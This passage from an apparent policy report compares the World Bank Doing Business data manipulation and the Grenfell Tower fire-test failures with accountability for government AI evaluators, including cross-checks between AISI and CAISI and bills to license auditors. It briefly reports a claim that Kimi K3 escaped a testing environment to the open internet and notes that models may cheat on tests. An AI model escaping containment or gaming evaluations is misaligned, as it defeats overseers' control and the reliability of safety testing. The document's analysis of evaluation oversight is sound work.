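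The lawyers relied on the earlier reviews of the data instead of checking it themselves. They could not recover messages from many phones, because the Bank wiped devices when employees left or upgraded. Unlike the Grenfell Tower inquiry, they could not compel witnesses to testify, but Kim, Georgieva and Djankov all gave interviews. Their report covered the conduct of the Bank's leaders. A second report, on staff misconduct, was to go to the human resources department, and its outcome does not appear to be public.

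Alfaro and colleagues, the six economists on the methods panel, finished their review two weeks before WilmerHale submitted its report, and they complained that they still didn't know who had requested the changes. They could examine how the team turned answers into scores, but investigating the manipulation was outside their remit. They said the Bank had never released the underlying data or the questionnaires. The Bank had said in its *Doing Business 2020 data notes* that sample questionnaires and the details behind the indicators were online. The two accounts conflict over the questionnaires, but the Bank did not claim to have published each expert's answers, which outsiders would have needed to spot a suspicious entry.

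### Who was responsible

Georgieva had left the Bank in 2019 to run the International Monetary Fund (IMF). In a statement from the IMF (2021), she said she disagreed "fundamentally" with WilmerHale's findings about her role. The next day she told IMF staff that she had never pressured anyone to manipulate data (Shalal and Lawder, 2021, *IMF chief in spotlight after China rigging report*). She also denied asking Djankov to get involved.

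Kim said he had wanted to know where China would rank and that his aides might have taken this as an instruction to improve its rank. The lawyers found no proof that he had ordered an improper change. Djankov denied any role in revising the 2018 edition and could not remember an email in which he had called the altered figures "excellent work". He stood by his decision on Azerbaijan. On Saudi Arabia, he said two regional officials had objected to Jordan's first place, but both denied suggesting that the team remove Jordan from that position.

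The evidence that staff altered the data is much stronger than the evidence about what Georgieva intended. Several witnesses said she took charge of the problem of China's rank, and she acknowledged collecting a copy of the report from a manager's home, something she had never done before. But Machen and colleagues quote no message in which she ordered the three changes. Much of the case against her comes from people who made or accepted those changes and had reason to blame someone senior. Emails and door records supported their account of Djankov's part, which makes the rest of their account more believable but doesn't prove it.

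The IMF's board questioned both Georgieva and the lawyers. On 11 October 2021 it decided that the evidence "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had played an improper role, and it kept her in her post, according to *IMF backs Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated* (Kurtenbach, 2021). The board's wording leaves open whether she did anything wrong.

The board also had an interest in the outcome. Its members represent governments, and European governments, which by custom choose the head of the IMF, had wanted the matter settled quickly, according to BusinessLIVE's *IMF board backs Kristalina Georgieva but US is still wary* (2021). RFE/RL's *IMF Reaffirms 'Full Confidence' In Georgieva After Probe Into Data-Rigging Claims* reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Janet Yellen, called for further steps to protect data and whistleblowers. The IMF later reviewed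 its own safeguards and issued a statement on them in June 2022.

### The earlier allegation about Chile

An outside audit found no manipulation in an earlier dispute over Chile's rankings. In January 2018 Paul Romer, then the Bank's chief economist, told the *Wall Street Journal* that changes to the rankings' method had unfairly affected Chile. The country had tended to fall in the rankings under its left-wing president, Michelle Bachelet, and to rise under the conservative Sebastián Piñera. Romer suggested that politics might have played a part, then withdrew the suggestion and left the Bank the same month.

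Repeated changes of method can cause large swings in a country's rank without any bias against that country. Researchers at the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, recalculated Chile's ranks using a constant method and found that most of the swing disappeared. They could do this because the change of method and the indicator scores were public.

Romer, the former chief economist, later argued in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that the events of 2017 had justified his concern about how easily someone could manipulate the rankings. He was right about the general weakness, even though his Chile allegation failed. When he made that allegation, the altered China figures had been in print for over two months. An audit of Chile's data would not be expected to find them, so its clean result did not show that the rest of the report was sound.

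### The end of the series and B-READY

The Bank ended Doing Business on 16 September 2021, the day it released WilmerHale's findings. It left the corrected historical data online as a spreadsheet. Critics of the rankings were not satisfied, and the Bretton Woods Project called the planned replacement a rebranding in *Death of Doing Business report greatly exaggerated* (2021).

The Bank outlined that replacement in February 2022, according to the Independent Evaluation Group, its internal evaluation office. It became Business Ready, or B-READY, whose first edition covered 50 economies in October 2024. B-READY scores countries in separate areas and has no overall ranking, so a government can no longer ask the Bank to protect its overall rank, though it can still care a great deal about its score in a particular area.

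B-READY surveys companies about their experience as well as asking experts about the rules. The Bank publishes a manual on how staff must handle the data, and it releases detailed data with tools for reproducing the scores. These measures follow much of the methods panel's recommendations. The panel had also wanted a permanent outside board to reproduce the results before publication, and a ban on the Bank selling advice about raising scores. The ban would have addressed the Bank's financial interest in the results, which releasing data does not remove.

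### When recomputing a result helps

Before staff came forward, anyone who averaged China's ten published topic scores would have got its published overall score, because the arithmetic was correct and the fault was in three of the inputs. Azerbaijan's government had good reason to question its result, and 189 other governments also followed the rankings, but none of them publicly exposed the altered entries.

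Recalculating the ranks helped only after staff had identified those entries. The Bank could then restore the earlier values and work out the correct ranks within six months, without asking the experts to fill in their questionnaires again. CAISI's scoring method also has a published formula, so outsiders can check its arithmetic in much the same way. But they too would miss a result that someone had altered or left out before the calculation.

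A complete record of an AI test could be better evidence than the Bank had. A transcript shows what a model did on each attempt, while a Doing Business entry often depended on how staff interpreted a few experts' opinions. But lost transcripts may be impossible to replace, because the developer may have withdrawn the version of the model that the evaluator tested, especially if that version had reduced safeguards. In the Bank's case, investigators in 2020 could still read the Chinese law that staff had rescored in 2017.

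The Bank also had a finished draft that ranked China 85th, which managers had already emailed to one another. But if an AI evaluator decides in advance not to run a long or expensive test, there may be no alarming result to restore. Investigators might find the messages behind that decision, but they would have to run the test to learn the result, and the model might no longer be available.

Kim, Georgieva and Djankov had all left the Bank by the time the inquiries began, which also helped the investigators. At CAISI, staff would have to report officials who are still in charge, and no independent board could hire a law firm to examine those officials' emails. An evaluator could at least keep every version of each score, record who changed it and why, and store a copy where its managers cannot edit it.

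## Fire tests and the Grenfell Tower inquiry

In the early hours of 14 June 2017, a kitchen fire broke out in Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London. It reached the outside of the building and spread up and around it, killing 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the concrete walls with aluminium panels that had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. A government-funded test 16 years before the fire had shown how dangerous such panels were. Unlike the World Bank figures that staff altered before publication, this test result seems not to have been changed, but the officials who received it neither published it nor acted on it.

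The Building Research Establishment (BRE) carried out the test. It had been the national centre for building science for 80 years when the government privatised it in 1997. Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 25* explained that BRE then had to win work from commercial clients and bid for government research contracts. It therefore tested products for the companies that made them while advising the government on fire safety. For many years nobody else in Britain could run the standard large-scale test of cladding.

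### The 2001 test

British guidance on tall buildings relied mainly on a rating called Class 0 to judge cladding. Manufacturers earned it by putting small samples through two laboratory tests, which measured how readily the surface spread flame and gave off heat. A panel with an aluminium skin can do well in such tests whatever is behind the skin. In 1999 a parliamentary committee recommended that all cladding should either be non-combustible or pass a large-scale test, and said that it should not take a deadly fire to prompt reasonable precautions. The housing department kept Class 0 in its guidance, offered the large-scale test as an alternative, and hired BRE to do more research.

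Moore-Bick, Akbor and Istephan (2024), who ran the public inquiry into the fire, reported that BRE tested 11 products that manufacturers sold as Class 0, and only four earned the rating. One of the four was an aluminium panel with a polyethylene core. In 2001 BRE mounted panels of this kind on a tall rig and lit a fire at the bottom. Within three minutes the outside of the wall exceeded the temperature limit, and molten aluminium began to drip. At five minutes the flames were 20 metres high, about twice the height of the test facility. Staff put the fire out less than a minute later. The test was supposed to last half an hour, according to The Independent.

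In September 2002, BRE sent its report to Anthony Burd, the department official managing the project. The department discussed it with an advisory group drawn from building owners and the construction industry. Sarah Colwell, the BRE scientist who led the research, had watched the test and was shocked by how fast the fire grew, but her report didn't convey that. It called the panel an "aluminium sheet", noted that it met Class 0 but was among the worst performers in other tests, and suggested that the matter might need further consideration. Seven products had failed Class 0, but nobody told their makers or the trading standards authorities.

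### Why nobody acted on it

BRE thought its job was to supply technical facts and that the department should decide what they meant. Burd seems to have thought BRE should explain why the results mattered. He also believed the law already barred builders from using such panels on tall buildings, because of its general requirement that walls resist the spread of fire. But many builders treated the detailed guidance as the rule, and the guidance still accepted Class 0.

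Debbie Smith, a former managing director of BRE, told the inquiry that the government had no doubt these panels should never be used on tall buildings, according to Inside Housing's *Catastrophic fire test in 2002 meant government should have had no doubt*. She also said the government was responsible for publishing the findings. Moore-Bick and colleagues were not convinced that officials had understood the danger so clearly, because BRE had never formally given them that opinion.

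The inquiry found no evidence that the department had deliberately suppressed the result, and concluded that officials had shelved it and then forgotten it. Later in June 2017 Smith attended a meeting to advise the government on Grenfell's cladding, along with Brian Martin, an official who had worked on the same research while at BRE. Neither mentioned the test. That fits the inquiry's explanation, though people who remembered an embarrassing result might also have kept quiet. The public learned of the test only when the BBC revealed it in 2021, and BRE first confirmed the 20-metre flames at the inquiry the next year, according to the BBC's *Grenfell Tower*.

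The department had other chances to find the problem. From 1988 it paid BRE to study real fires and say whether the building rules were working. A fire at Lakanal House in south London killed six people in July 2009. Martin told BRE 25 days later that it need not visit the building again, although BRE had not yet tested the wall panels. From 2012 BRE's contract barred it from recommending changes to the rules.

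BRE's own work was also often superficial. It wrote up fires in two London towers, in 2010 and 2012, from news reports, without visiting either. After Grenfell, both buildings turned out to have polyethylene-cored panels. A YouTube video posted on the day of the 2010 fire had shown flames climbing the outside of the tower. In its reports, BRE nevertheless kept assuring the department that its guidance was effective. The government was a paying client and preferred reassurance, and Moore-Bick and colleagues concluded that BRE knew ministers did not want more regulation and chose not to offer unwelcome advice.

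### What the manufacturers did

The large-scale test, BS 8414, measures how fire spreads up a complete wall. A company supplies the materials and has them built onto a rig, and BRE lights a large wood fire at the base. The wall fails if, among other things, the temperature at sensors five metres above the fire chamber rises by more than 600°C and stays that high for at least 30 seconds in the first 15 minutes. A pass applies only to the exact combination of materials tested, and the same insulation could fail badly behind different panels.

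Celotex made most of the insulation used on Grenfell Tower. A wall containing its product failed the test in February 2014. For a second test that May, Celotex added fire-resistant magnesium oxide boards where they would help the wall pass. The wall passed, and neither official report mentioned the boards. Celotex then marketed the insulation for tall buildings, and the inquiry judged its conduct dishonest. The company has since said that independent tests of the system it had described to customers met the criteria. If so, the original claim may have been partly right, but customers in 2014 had no honest evidence for it.

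Kingspan made the K15 insulation that formed a small part of Grenfell's walls. K15 had passed a fire test in 2005 as part of one particular wall design, and Kingspan cited that result for years as though it covered tall buildings of any design. In 2006 the company changed how it made K15 but kept citing the test of the old version. A test that included the new version in December 2007 ended disastrously, but Kingspan did not withdraw the 2005 report until 2020. It has acknowledged serious failings in its British insulation business, but points out that the inquiry did not find that they caused the fire.

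Arconic's French subsidiary supplied the aluminium panels. The inquiry found that the subsidiary had held test results since 2005 showing that the panels burned much worse when folded into boxes, as they were at Grenfell, and that it had hidden the extent of the danger. Arconic denies misleading anyone. In its statement, reproduced in Designing Buildings' *Product manufacturers respond to Grenfell inquiry phase 2 final report*, Arconic acknowledged that the subsidiary had supplied some of the refurbishment's materials and said it had cooperated with the inquiry.

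### What the testers, certifiers and accreditor did

Celotex could hide the boards because BRE didn't check the wall properly. The Construction Index's *Grenfell report exposes BRE post privatisation failings* reprinted the inquiry's findings on this at length. BRE's staff did not carefully identify the materials that arrived for a test and had no training in reading the drawings they were supposed to check the wall against. The drawings for the second Celotex test arrived after the test, so Phil Clark, the test hall manager, drafted the report from the drawings for the first test. BRE maintained that the customer was responsible for the wall's design, but the inquiry replied that this had never prevented BRE from recording the materials it tested.

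Some BRE staff also helped the customers. The inquiry found that Clark had advised Celotex more than once on how to improve its wall after the first test failed, and that he knew about the extra boards. Clark denied giving the advice, but he was recorded during a Kingspan test in March 2014 advising that company on how to argue about the results. After the 2007 test, BRE staff told Kingspan privately that its insulation had kept burning once the flame source was out. At Kingspan's insistence, BRE's report recorded only that the system as a whole had not met the criteria. That was true, but readers could not tell from it that the insulation was part of the problem.

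BRE had never trained Clark in independence or impartiality, and the inquiry concluded that he did not know what conduct was acceptable. Many of the lapses seem to have come from familiarity with customers and poor management, with no sign of bribery. A ban on payments would have prevented few of them, and better records of the materials would have exposed more, whatever the motives.

BRE told The Construction Index that it welcomed the inquiry's report, and that it would review the recommendations and work with the government on a new testing regime. Its statement did not address the individual findings.

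Architects and building inspectors often relied on a certificate instead of reading the test reports. The British Board of Agrément (BBA), a private body that manufacturers pay, issued certificates for both Arconic's panels and Kingspan's K15. The inquiry thought the two companies' deceptions worked largely because the BBA was incompetent, and that the BBA was too ready to accommodate its customers. The companies were responsible for deceiving the BBA, but the BBA had agreed to check their claims and didn't do so rigorously.

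The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) is supposed to catch failings like these. It assesses laboratories and certifiers, including BRE and the BBA, and can suspend or withdraw their accreditation. The inquiry found UKAS "too lenient" with the BBA, according to *Grenfell Tower Inquiry report learnings for the TIC sector* (2024) by the BMTA, a trade body for testing companies. UKAS didn't keep to its own policy of watching BRE carry out a live test every four years. It also relied heavily on the organisations it assessed to report their own weaknesses. Flaws in its assessments of both bodies persisted after the fire.

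An assessor visiting once every four years would probably have missed the Celotex test itself. But an assessor who watched any large test closely could have asked how staff knew that the wall matched the drawings, and the staff would have had no good answer. UKAS said it had cooperated fully with the inquiry and had already changed its assessments in response to the fire.

### What the inquiry could and couldn't do

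The inquiry had far stronger powers than the lawyers who investigated the World Bank. Under the Inquiries Act 2005, its chairman could order people to hand over documents, provide written statements and give evidence under oath. Anyone who refused without a good excuse, or who deliberately destroyed or distorted evidence, could be prosecuted. But the chairman could not enforce these powers abroad, and several of the Arconic subsidiary's current and former employees in France refused to attend, citing a French law that restricts giving evidence to foreign proceedings. A British inquiry into an AI evaluation might have the same difficulty with a developer's staff in California.

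Witnesses also worried about incriminating themselves. Hearings in the second phase, which covered the causes, stopped for about five weeks in early 2020 while the Attorney General gave an undertaking that prosecutors would not use witnesses' own evidence against them. That made it easier for witnesses to be frank, but the police had to build their case without what witnesses admitted to the inquiry.

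The second phase alone had 312 days of hearings. The inquiry published every statement and document put in evidence and broadcast the hearings live. It then sent the relevant draft chapters to 247 people and organisations it might criticise and gave them a chance to respond, which took almost a year. Moore-Bick and colleagues changed some of their conclusions as a result. The final report came out in September 2024, more than seven years after the fire, and the inquiry cost the public over £150 million.

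The Act forbids an inquiry from ruling on anyone's civil or criminal liability. It may state facts from which others could infer liability, and the Grenfell inquiry did so bluntly, but it could only recommend changes. It could not fine a manufacturer, close a laboratory or order the department to rewrite its guidance. Ministers also decide whether to hold an inquiry and what it may examine, and the Prime Minister excluded wider questions about social housing from this one. So if a government AI evaluator were at fault, the government would decide whether to hold an inquiry into it.

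### What has happened since the report

The inquiry's central recommendation was a single construction regulator that would oversee the industry and take charge of testing and certifying products, according to CMS's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Final Report* and other coverage. In February 2025 the government agreed to create a single regulator, but said it should not test or certify products itself because that would create a new conflict of interest. The change would take years and need new legislation. A year later, the department reported its progress to Parliament in the Ministry of Housing, Communities & Local Government's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report Government Response* (2026). The government had long before banned metal panels with plain polyethylene cores from the outside of buildings of any height.

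On 30 September 2026 the Metropolitan Police sent its full case files to prosecutors. The files cover 54 people and 20 organisations, including the housing ministry, according to Designing Buildings' *Grenfell investigation files passed to CPS* (2026). The same day the housing secretary, Angela Rayner, apologised "on behalf of the British state". Hits Radio's *Grenfell fire investigators pass files on 20 firms and 54 people* reported that possible charges include corporate manslaughter, gross negligence manslaughter, fraud and misconduct in public office, and that prosecutors have promised decisions by the tenth anniversary of the fire in June 2027.

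Any trials would be difficult. In Law360's *Grenfell Prosecutors Face Difficult Path From Inquiry To Trial*, lawyers pointed to the many possible defendants and the long, tangled chains of responsibility. Corporate manslaughter law can apply to government departments, but it exempts public policy decisions and covers only conduct since April 2008, so shelving the test result in 2002 could not support that charge on its own. About 900 bereaved relatives, survivors and residents settled a civil claim in 2023, so that case produced no judgment on who was at fault.

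### How far the comparison with AI testing goes

The secrecy is the closest parallel. People outside the department and its circle of advisers could not ask for the 2001 result because they did not know the test had taken place, and outsiders are in much the same position with most of CAISI's unpublished evaluations. The housing department had less reason for secrecy than AI evaluators have, because a warning about the panels would mostly have helped people avoid them. An evaluator that published a list of the models it had tested could include the dates and the name of the official who received each result, so that an MP or a journalist would know whom to ask.

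AI testers could also leave it to someone else to interpret a result, as BRE did. Testers may report an alarming score and assume that officials will see what it means, while the officials assume that testers would have told them if it were urgent. To prevent this, a government could require testers to state their advice in plain words and a named official to reply in writing by a fixed date.

The comparison is weaker on money, because BRE's customers paid for their tests and could take other work elsewhere, whereas AISI and CAISI depend on developers only for access. Private evaluators that developers hire are more like BRE. Kingspan's influence over the wording of the 2007 report shows why it matters that developers can comment on a draft before publication. An evaluator could publish those comments, or at least record every change it made because of them.

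Kingspan's use of an old test is an even more practical warning, because developers change their models far more often than manufacturers change insulation. An evaluation should identify the exact version tested and which safeguards were on, and a developer shouldn't cite it for a later version without new tests. UKAS's failures are relevant to proposals to accredit AI auditors, though they don't show that accreditation is useless. An accreditor that mostly reads an auditor's paperwork will miss a good deal, so it needs to watch live tests and sometimes repeat one.

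In other ways, AI evaluators would be harder to hold to account. BS 8414 had an agreed pass mark, so anyone who saw the 2001 figures could tell that the wall had failed. There is no comparable agreement on how well a model must be able to hack before it counts as dangerous, so an evaluator can defend a mild verdict as a matter of judgement.

The timescales also differ. The panels stayed on buildings for years, and a warning in 2002 could have kept them off Grenfell Tower when builders chose its cladding more than a decade later. Developers replace AI models within months, so even a much shorter delay in warning people would be too long. Ministers set up the Grenfell inquiry because 72 people died in one building in one night. If a lenient evaluation contributed to thousands of small frauds or break-ins over several years, there might be no single event to prompt an inquiry.

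## Cross-checking one evaluator against another

For many years no other laboratory in Britain could contradict BRE's reports on cladding. Several governments now have AI testing institutes, and some of these institutes examine the same models. If one understates a danger, another could publish a higher figure. So far the institutes have mostly cooperated to divide up work and improve their methods, which does much less to catch misleading reports.

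### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

AISI and CAISI published their preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot AI released the model. According to NIST, they relied mainly on two tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and scores how far it gets towards a working attack on each. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

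Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, while leading American models averaged 76%. Kimi K3 never ran code of its choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In the simulated network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps and the American models 28.5, though Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

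Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in these tests, which shows that it will help when someone gives it a technical task. The two bodies did not report how often it refuses openly criminal requests, though CAISI had measured this for GLM-5.2.

The assessment attributes everything to "UK AISI / CAISI", without stating which body ran which test or giving separate results. The Last Ones is AISI's test, and CAISI had used ExploitBench in its own report on GLM-5.2, so they probably divided the tests between them. That is a sensible way to examine a model within a week, but if only one team produced each figure, neither team checked the other's work. The joint page also gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, whereas CAISI had reported 21.4% six days earlier, and neither document explains the difference.

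In August a researcher outside both institutes reported that Kimi K3 had escaped from a testing environment and reached the open internet, according to a letter from Representative Ro Khanna published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats. AISI had said it would test Kimi K3 more fully once Moonshot released the weights, but its list of publications up to late October includes no such report. NIST's list shows no further joint assessment by early December.

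### Separate reports on the same models

The two institutes' separate reports provide a better check. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both of which CAISI had also tested. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, a model four months older. CAISI had also found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 at hacking, using different tasks. This agreement makes it less likely that either institute badly mismeasured GLM-5.2 relative to the American models.

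The results for DeepSeek are harder to compare because CAISI's estimate wasn't limited to hacking. AISI put V4 Pro five months behind on the short tasks and further behind in The Last Ones. CAISI's estimate was eight months. American officials and companies had taken comfort in estimates of that size, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But AISI's lower figure for short tasks doesn't show that CAISI understated DeepSeek's abilities.

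### The international network's joint tests

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Singapore. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It has since concentrated on the science of testing, according to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

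Its pilot exercise remains the clearest public evidence of how far official testers can differ. Three institutes tested the same open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published their scores:

| Institute | School mathematics | Reading comprehension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5% |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 73.3% ± 0.4 |
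| United States | 96.4% ± 0.5 | 82.7% ± 0.3 |

The teams compared their code and the model's answers to find out why their mathematics scores differed. They had used different rules for extracting an answer from the model's text and different limits on how long it could reason. Singapore's score rose by more than six points as a result of the comparison. Without the other two scores, Singapore's team might never have looked for a problem.

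In the reading test, the teams deliberately prompted the model in different ways. The American team spent extra time on its prompts, and the model scored almost ten points higher with them than with the British team's. The British score accurately recorded how the model did with basic instructions, but it would have been a poor guide to what the model could do.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) held a second exercise on testing in different languages. A third, in July 2025, covered AI agents, and the United States was not listed as a participant. According to AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the two models that graded agents' conduct disagreed with human graders about 23% and 28% of the time, and were more lenient in most languages. In the hacking tests, the agents ran into software bugs on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, which may have made them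 look less capable than they were.

Both faults could make an official report too reassuring, so finding them was useful. But the participants hid the names of the tested models and said they were more interested in methods than results. That probably makes it easier for institutes to admit mistakes, but it also means nobody can use the exercise to challenge a published finding about a particular developer.

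*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that testers comparing models always score answers the same way, but lets them vary the prompts if they want to measure each model's best performance. It doesn't cover tests of safeguards, most issues specific to agents, or how to interpret results, which are the areas where a dispute about a dangerous model is most likely.

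### How measurement laboratories compare results

National measurement laboratories have a more formal way to check one another. Each measures the same item, such as a metal weight, and states how uncertain its result is. They then calculate a score:

E = (x₁ − x₂) / √(U₁² + U₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two results, and U₁ and U₂ are their uncertainties. Each laboratory is 95% confident that the true value lies within this margin of its result. The denominator is the uncertainty of the difference. If E is above 1 or below −1, the results differ by more than the stated uncertainties can readily explain, and the laboratories should look for the cause.

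Suppose one AI institute finds that a model breaks into a test network in 30% of attempts, plus or minus 8 points, and another finds 52%, plus or minus 10. The difference is −22 points, and its uncertainty is √(64 + 100), or about 12.8. Dividing the difference by its uncertainty gives an E of about −1.7, so the institutes need to explain the gap.

The pilot's margins seem to be standard errors, which have to be roughly doubled to give 95% uncertainties. With the margins doubled, the British and American mathematics scores have an E of about −1, on the threshold, although the network described the corrected results as "aligned". The reading scores have an E of about −9, entirely because of the choice of prompts.

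The formula works only if the two measurements are independent. In formal comparisons between national laboratories, each laboratory submits its result before seeing the others'. If a result looks odd, the coordinator asks the laboratory that submitted it to check its arithmetic, without revealing whether the figure was too high or too low. AI institutes could do the same by depositing their results with a third institute before discussing them.

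The two institutes must also be measuring the same thing. For AI, this means testing the same version of the model with the same safeguards, and using the same tasks, number of attempts, token budget, tools and grading. But if both institutes follow the same weak procedure, they will get the same misleading answer. To deal with this, they could test twice, once with identical settings to find mistakes and once with each team trying to get the best performance it can from the model.

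A small test can also hide a large disagreement. If two institutes each made ten attempts and got three and seven successes, each result would have an uncertainty of about 28 points, and E would be just inside the threshold. To get the margins in the earlier example, they would need about 126 and 96 attempts. An institute could avoid awkward comparisons by running very few attempts, so the network would need to set a minimum.

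### What a second result can't settle

E does not show which institute is wrong. The lower score may come from weak testing, or the higher one from a model that cheated. The transcripts can often settle this, especially when the question is whether a model has a dangerous ability at all. If one team has a transcript of the model carrying out a genuine attack, the model has that ability, even if it failed every time in the other team's tests. Those failures affect only the estimate of how often it succeeds.

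Two institutes can also make the same mistake. AISI admitted that it had probably slightly underestimated open models because it hadn't tuned its tests for them, and critics made a similar complaint about CAISI. CAISI ran its version of ExploitBench in Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software, so a bug in Inspect could affect both institutes. Their governments are close allies, and AISI says the two institutes share research, staff and access to models under their 2024 agreement. These ties make cooperation easier but leave the institutes less independent of each other.

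A second institute can't cross-check another's results without access to the model. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting AISI test it first, although comparable American organisations had access, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. This was reportedly the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch. Even after release, only approved partners could use the model, so AISI couldn't simply buy access.

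Later that month the White House made its short-lived request for OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI. According to Kelly, an American official called this "our policy with every new frontier model". An outright ban would prevent a cross-check, but a delay need not, as long as the second institute eventually gets the same version with the same safeguards removed. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) noted that the June export controls had barred foreigners, including cyber defenders in partner countries, from Anthropic's models for less than three weeks.

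The EU's AI Office, with its legal power to demand access, could be a useful check on both AISI and CAISI once it starts testing leading models.

Secrecy is harder to overcome, because outsiders can't compare the NSA's classified assessments with anything. Officials from two countries, each with security clearance, could still compare their governments' results and publish only the value of E, the date and the type of test. That would show whether the two governments agreed, without revealing either success rate. But the public would have to trust both governments to report disagreements as well as agreements.

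### Would institutes go easy on one another?

Institutes could review one another's work, with access to transcripts, budgets and earlier drafts. Reviewers would understand the technical choices better than most auditors or MPs, and could find omitted results. However, an institute that expects to be reviewed in turn has a reason to soften its criticism.

Peer review among American audit firms gives some grounds for concern. The large firms reviewed one another for about 25 years, and critics pointed out that none had ever failed a review. Deloitte gave Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, a clean report around the time Enron collapsed in December 2001, though the review hadn't covered the Enron audit. Congress then created an independent inspector, which found significant problems at all four remaining large firms in its first, limited round of inspections.

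Those inspectors may have looked for different things, so the contrast doesn't prove that the earlier reviewers were lenient. Reviews of smaller firms also seem to have been informative, since Gilles Hilary and Clive Lennox found in 2005 that audit firms gained clients after clean reviews and lost them after critical ones.

Nuclear regulation is a closer parallel to AI institutes inside government departments. In 2007 a team that included regulators from other countries reviewed Japan's nuclear safety agency for the International Atomic Energy Agency. The safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The reviewers considered the agency effectively independent, though they suggested the law could make this clearer. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded that the regulators had colluded with the industry. Reviewers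 who spend only a few days with an agency's officials and documents may not see the pressure those officials are under.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that repeating the measurements works better. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors reported that about 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, but independent teams who measured the same chimneys found that about 59% did. The researchers then assigned some auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. This group was about 80% less likely than the other auditors to falsely report that a factory met the limit.

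Government AI institutes don't take fees from the developers they test, so they may have less reason to skew their results. Even so, an institute would find it harder to leave out an alarming result if another team might repeat any of its tests. The institutes' network could choose the tests and the second team at random, and publish the comparison with both institutes' names. But it can't make a member take part or correct a report. It could copy a modest sanction from the national measurement laboratories, which keep a public database of what each laboratory can reliably measure, and can suspend an entry if the laboratory's results don't support it.

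## Proposals for licensing and reviewing evaluators

The international network of AI institutes can't make a member correct a report. In 2026 American legislators and researchers proposed several bodies that might have that power over evaluators. Most of these would oversee independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private auditors licensed by the government to assess AI developers. Because the government would authorise IVOs, their faults would raise much the same questions as CAISI's.

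Two invented cases help to compare the proposals. In the first, the dropped finding, an evaluator discovers that a model can break into hospital networks and leaves this out of its report. In the second, the easy test, an evaluator gives one company's model 2.5 million tokens per task and a rival's model 50 million. In AISI's research, the same gap in tokens greatly changed the results.

### A legal basis for CAISI

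The AI Security and Innovation Act would put CAISI's duties into law. According to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), members of the House introduced the bill on 18 June and the House Science Committee advanced it a week later. The committee recorded the vote as 29 to 0. The full House doesn't appear to have voted on it.

The bill would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million a year. Its supporters wanted $100 million, but a House rule on spending ceilings stopped them, as Transformer reported. They also withdrew an amendment that would have let the centre hire as many technical experts as it needs. The bill calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and have more powers.

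Neither invented case would turn out very differently. A centre with a basis in law is harder to close, and its staff might find it a little easier to refuse an improper order. But none of the amendments on the committee's list covers publishing results or checking CAISI's findings. If CAISI dropped the hospital finding, outsiders would still depend on the inspector general, congressional auditors and the other existing remedies. A legal duty to publish that people could enforce in court would do more.

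### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. The bill would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office, CAISI would get $100 million a year for three years and would license independent verification organisations (IVOs) to audit large developers. It could revoke a licence if an IVO lost its independence, used obsolete methods or broke the rules. These developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its advice.

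The draft would also have CAISI keep testing models itself, so an IVO that found a danger CAISI had missed would embarrass the body that controls its licence. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that a licensing body shouldn't carry out evaluations, because of such conflicts of interest.

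Obernolte and Trahan never introduced the draft as a bill. Most Democrats thought it would override too many state laws, and the sponsors have tried to pass parts of it separately. The part on licensing became the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte announced it on 23 July in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The House referred it to committee the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and there is no sign that a committee has approved it. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

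The FRONTIER Act gives the job of licensing evaluators to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, chosen by the Commerce Secretary. The Act covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), which would report at least every six months on whether the developer was keeping catastrophic risks to an acceptable level.

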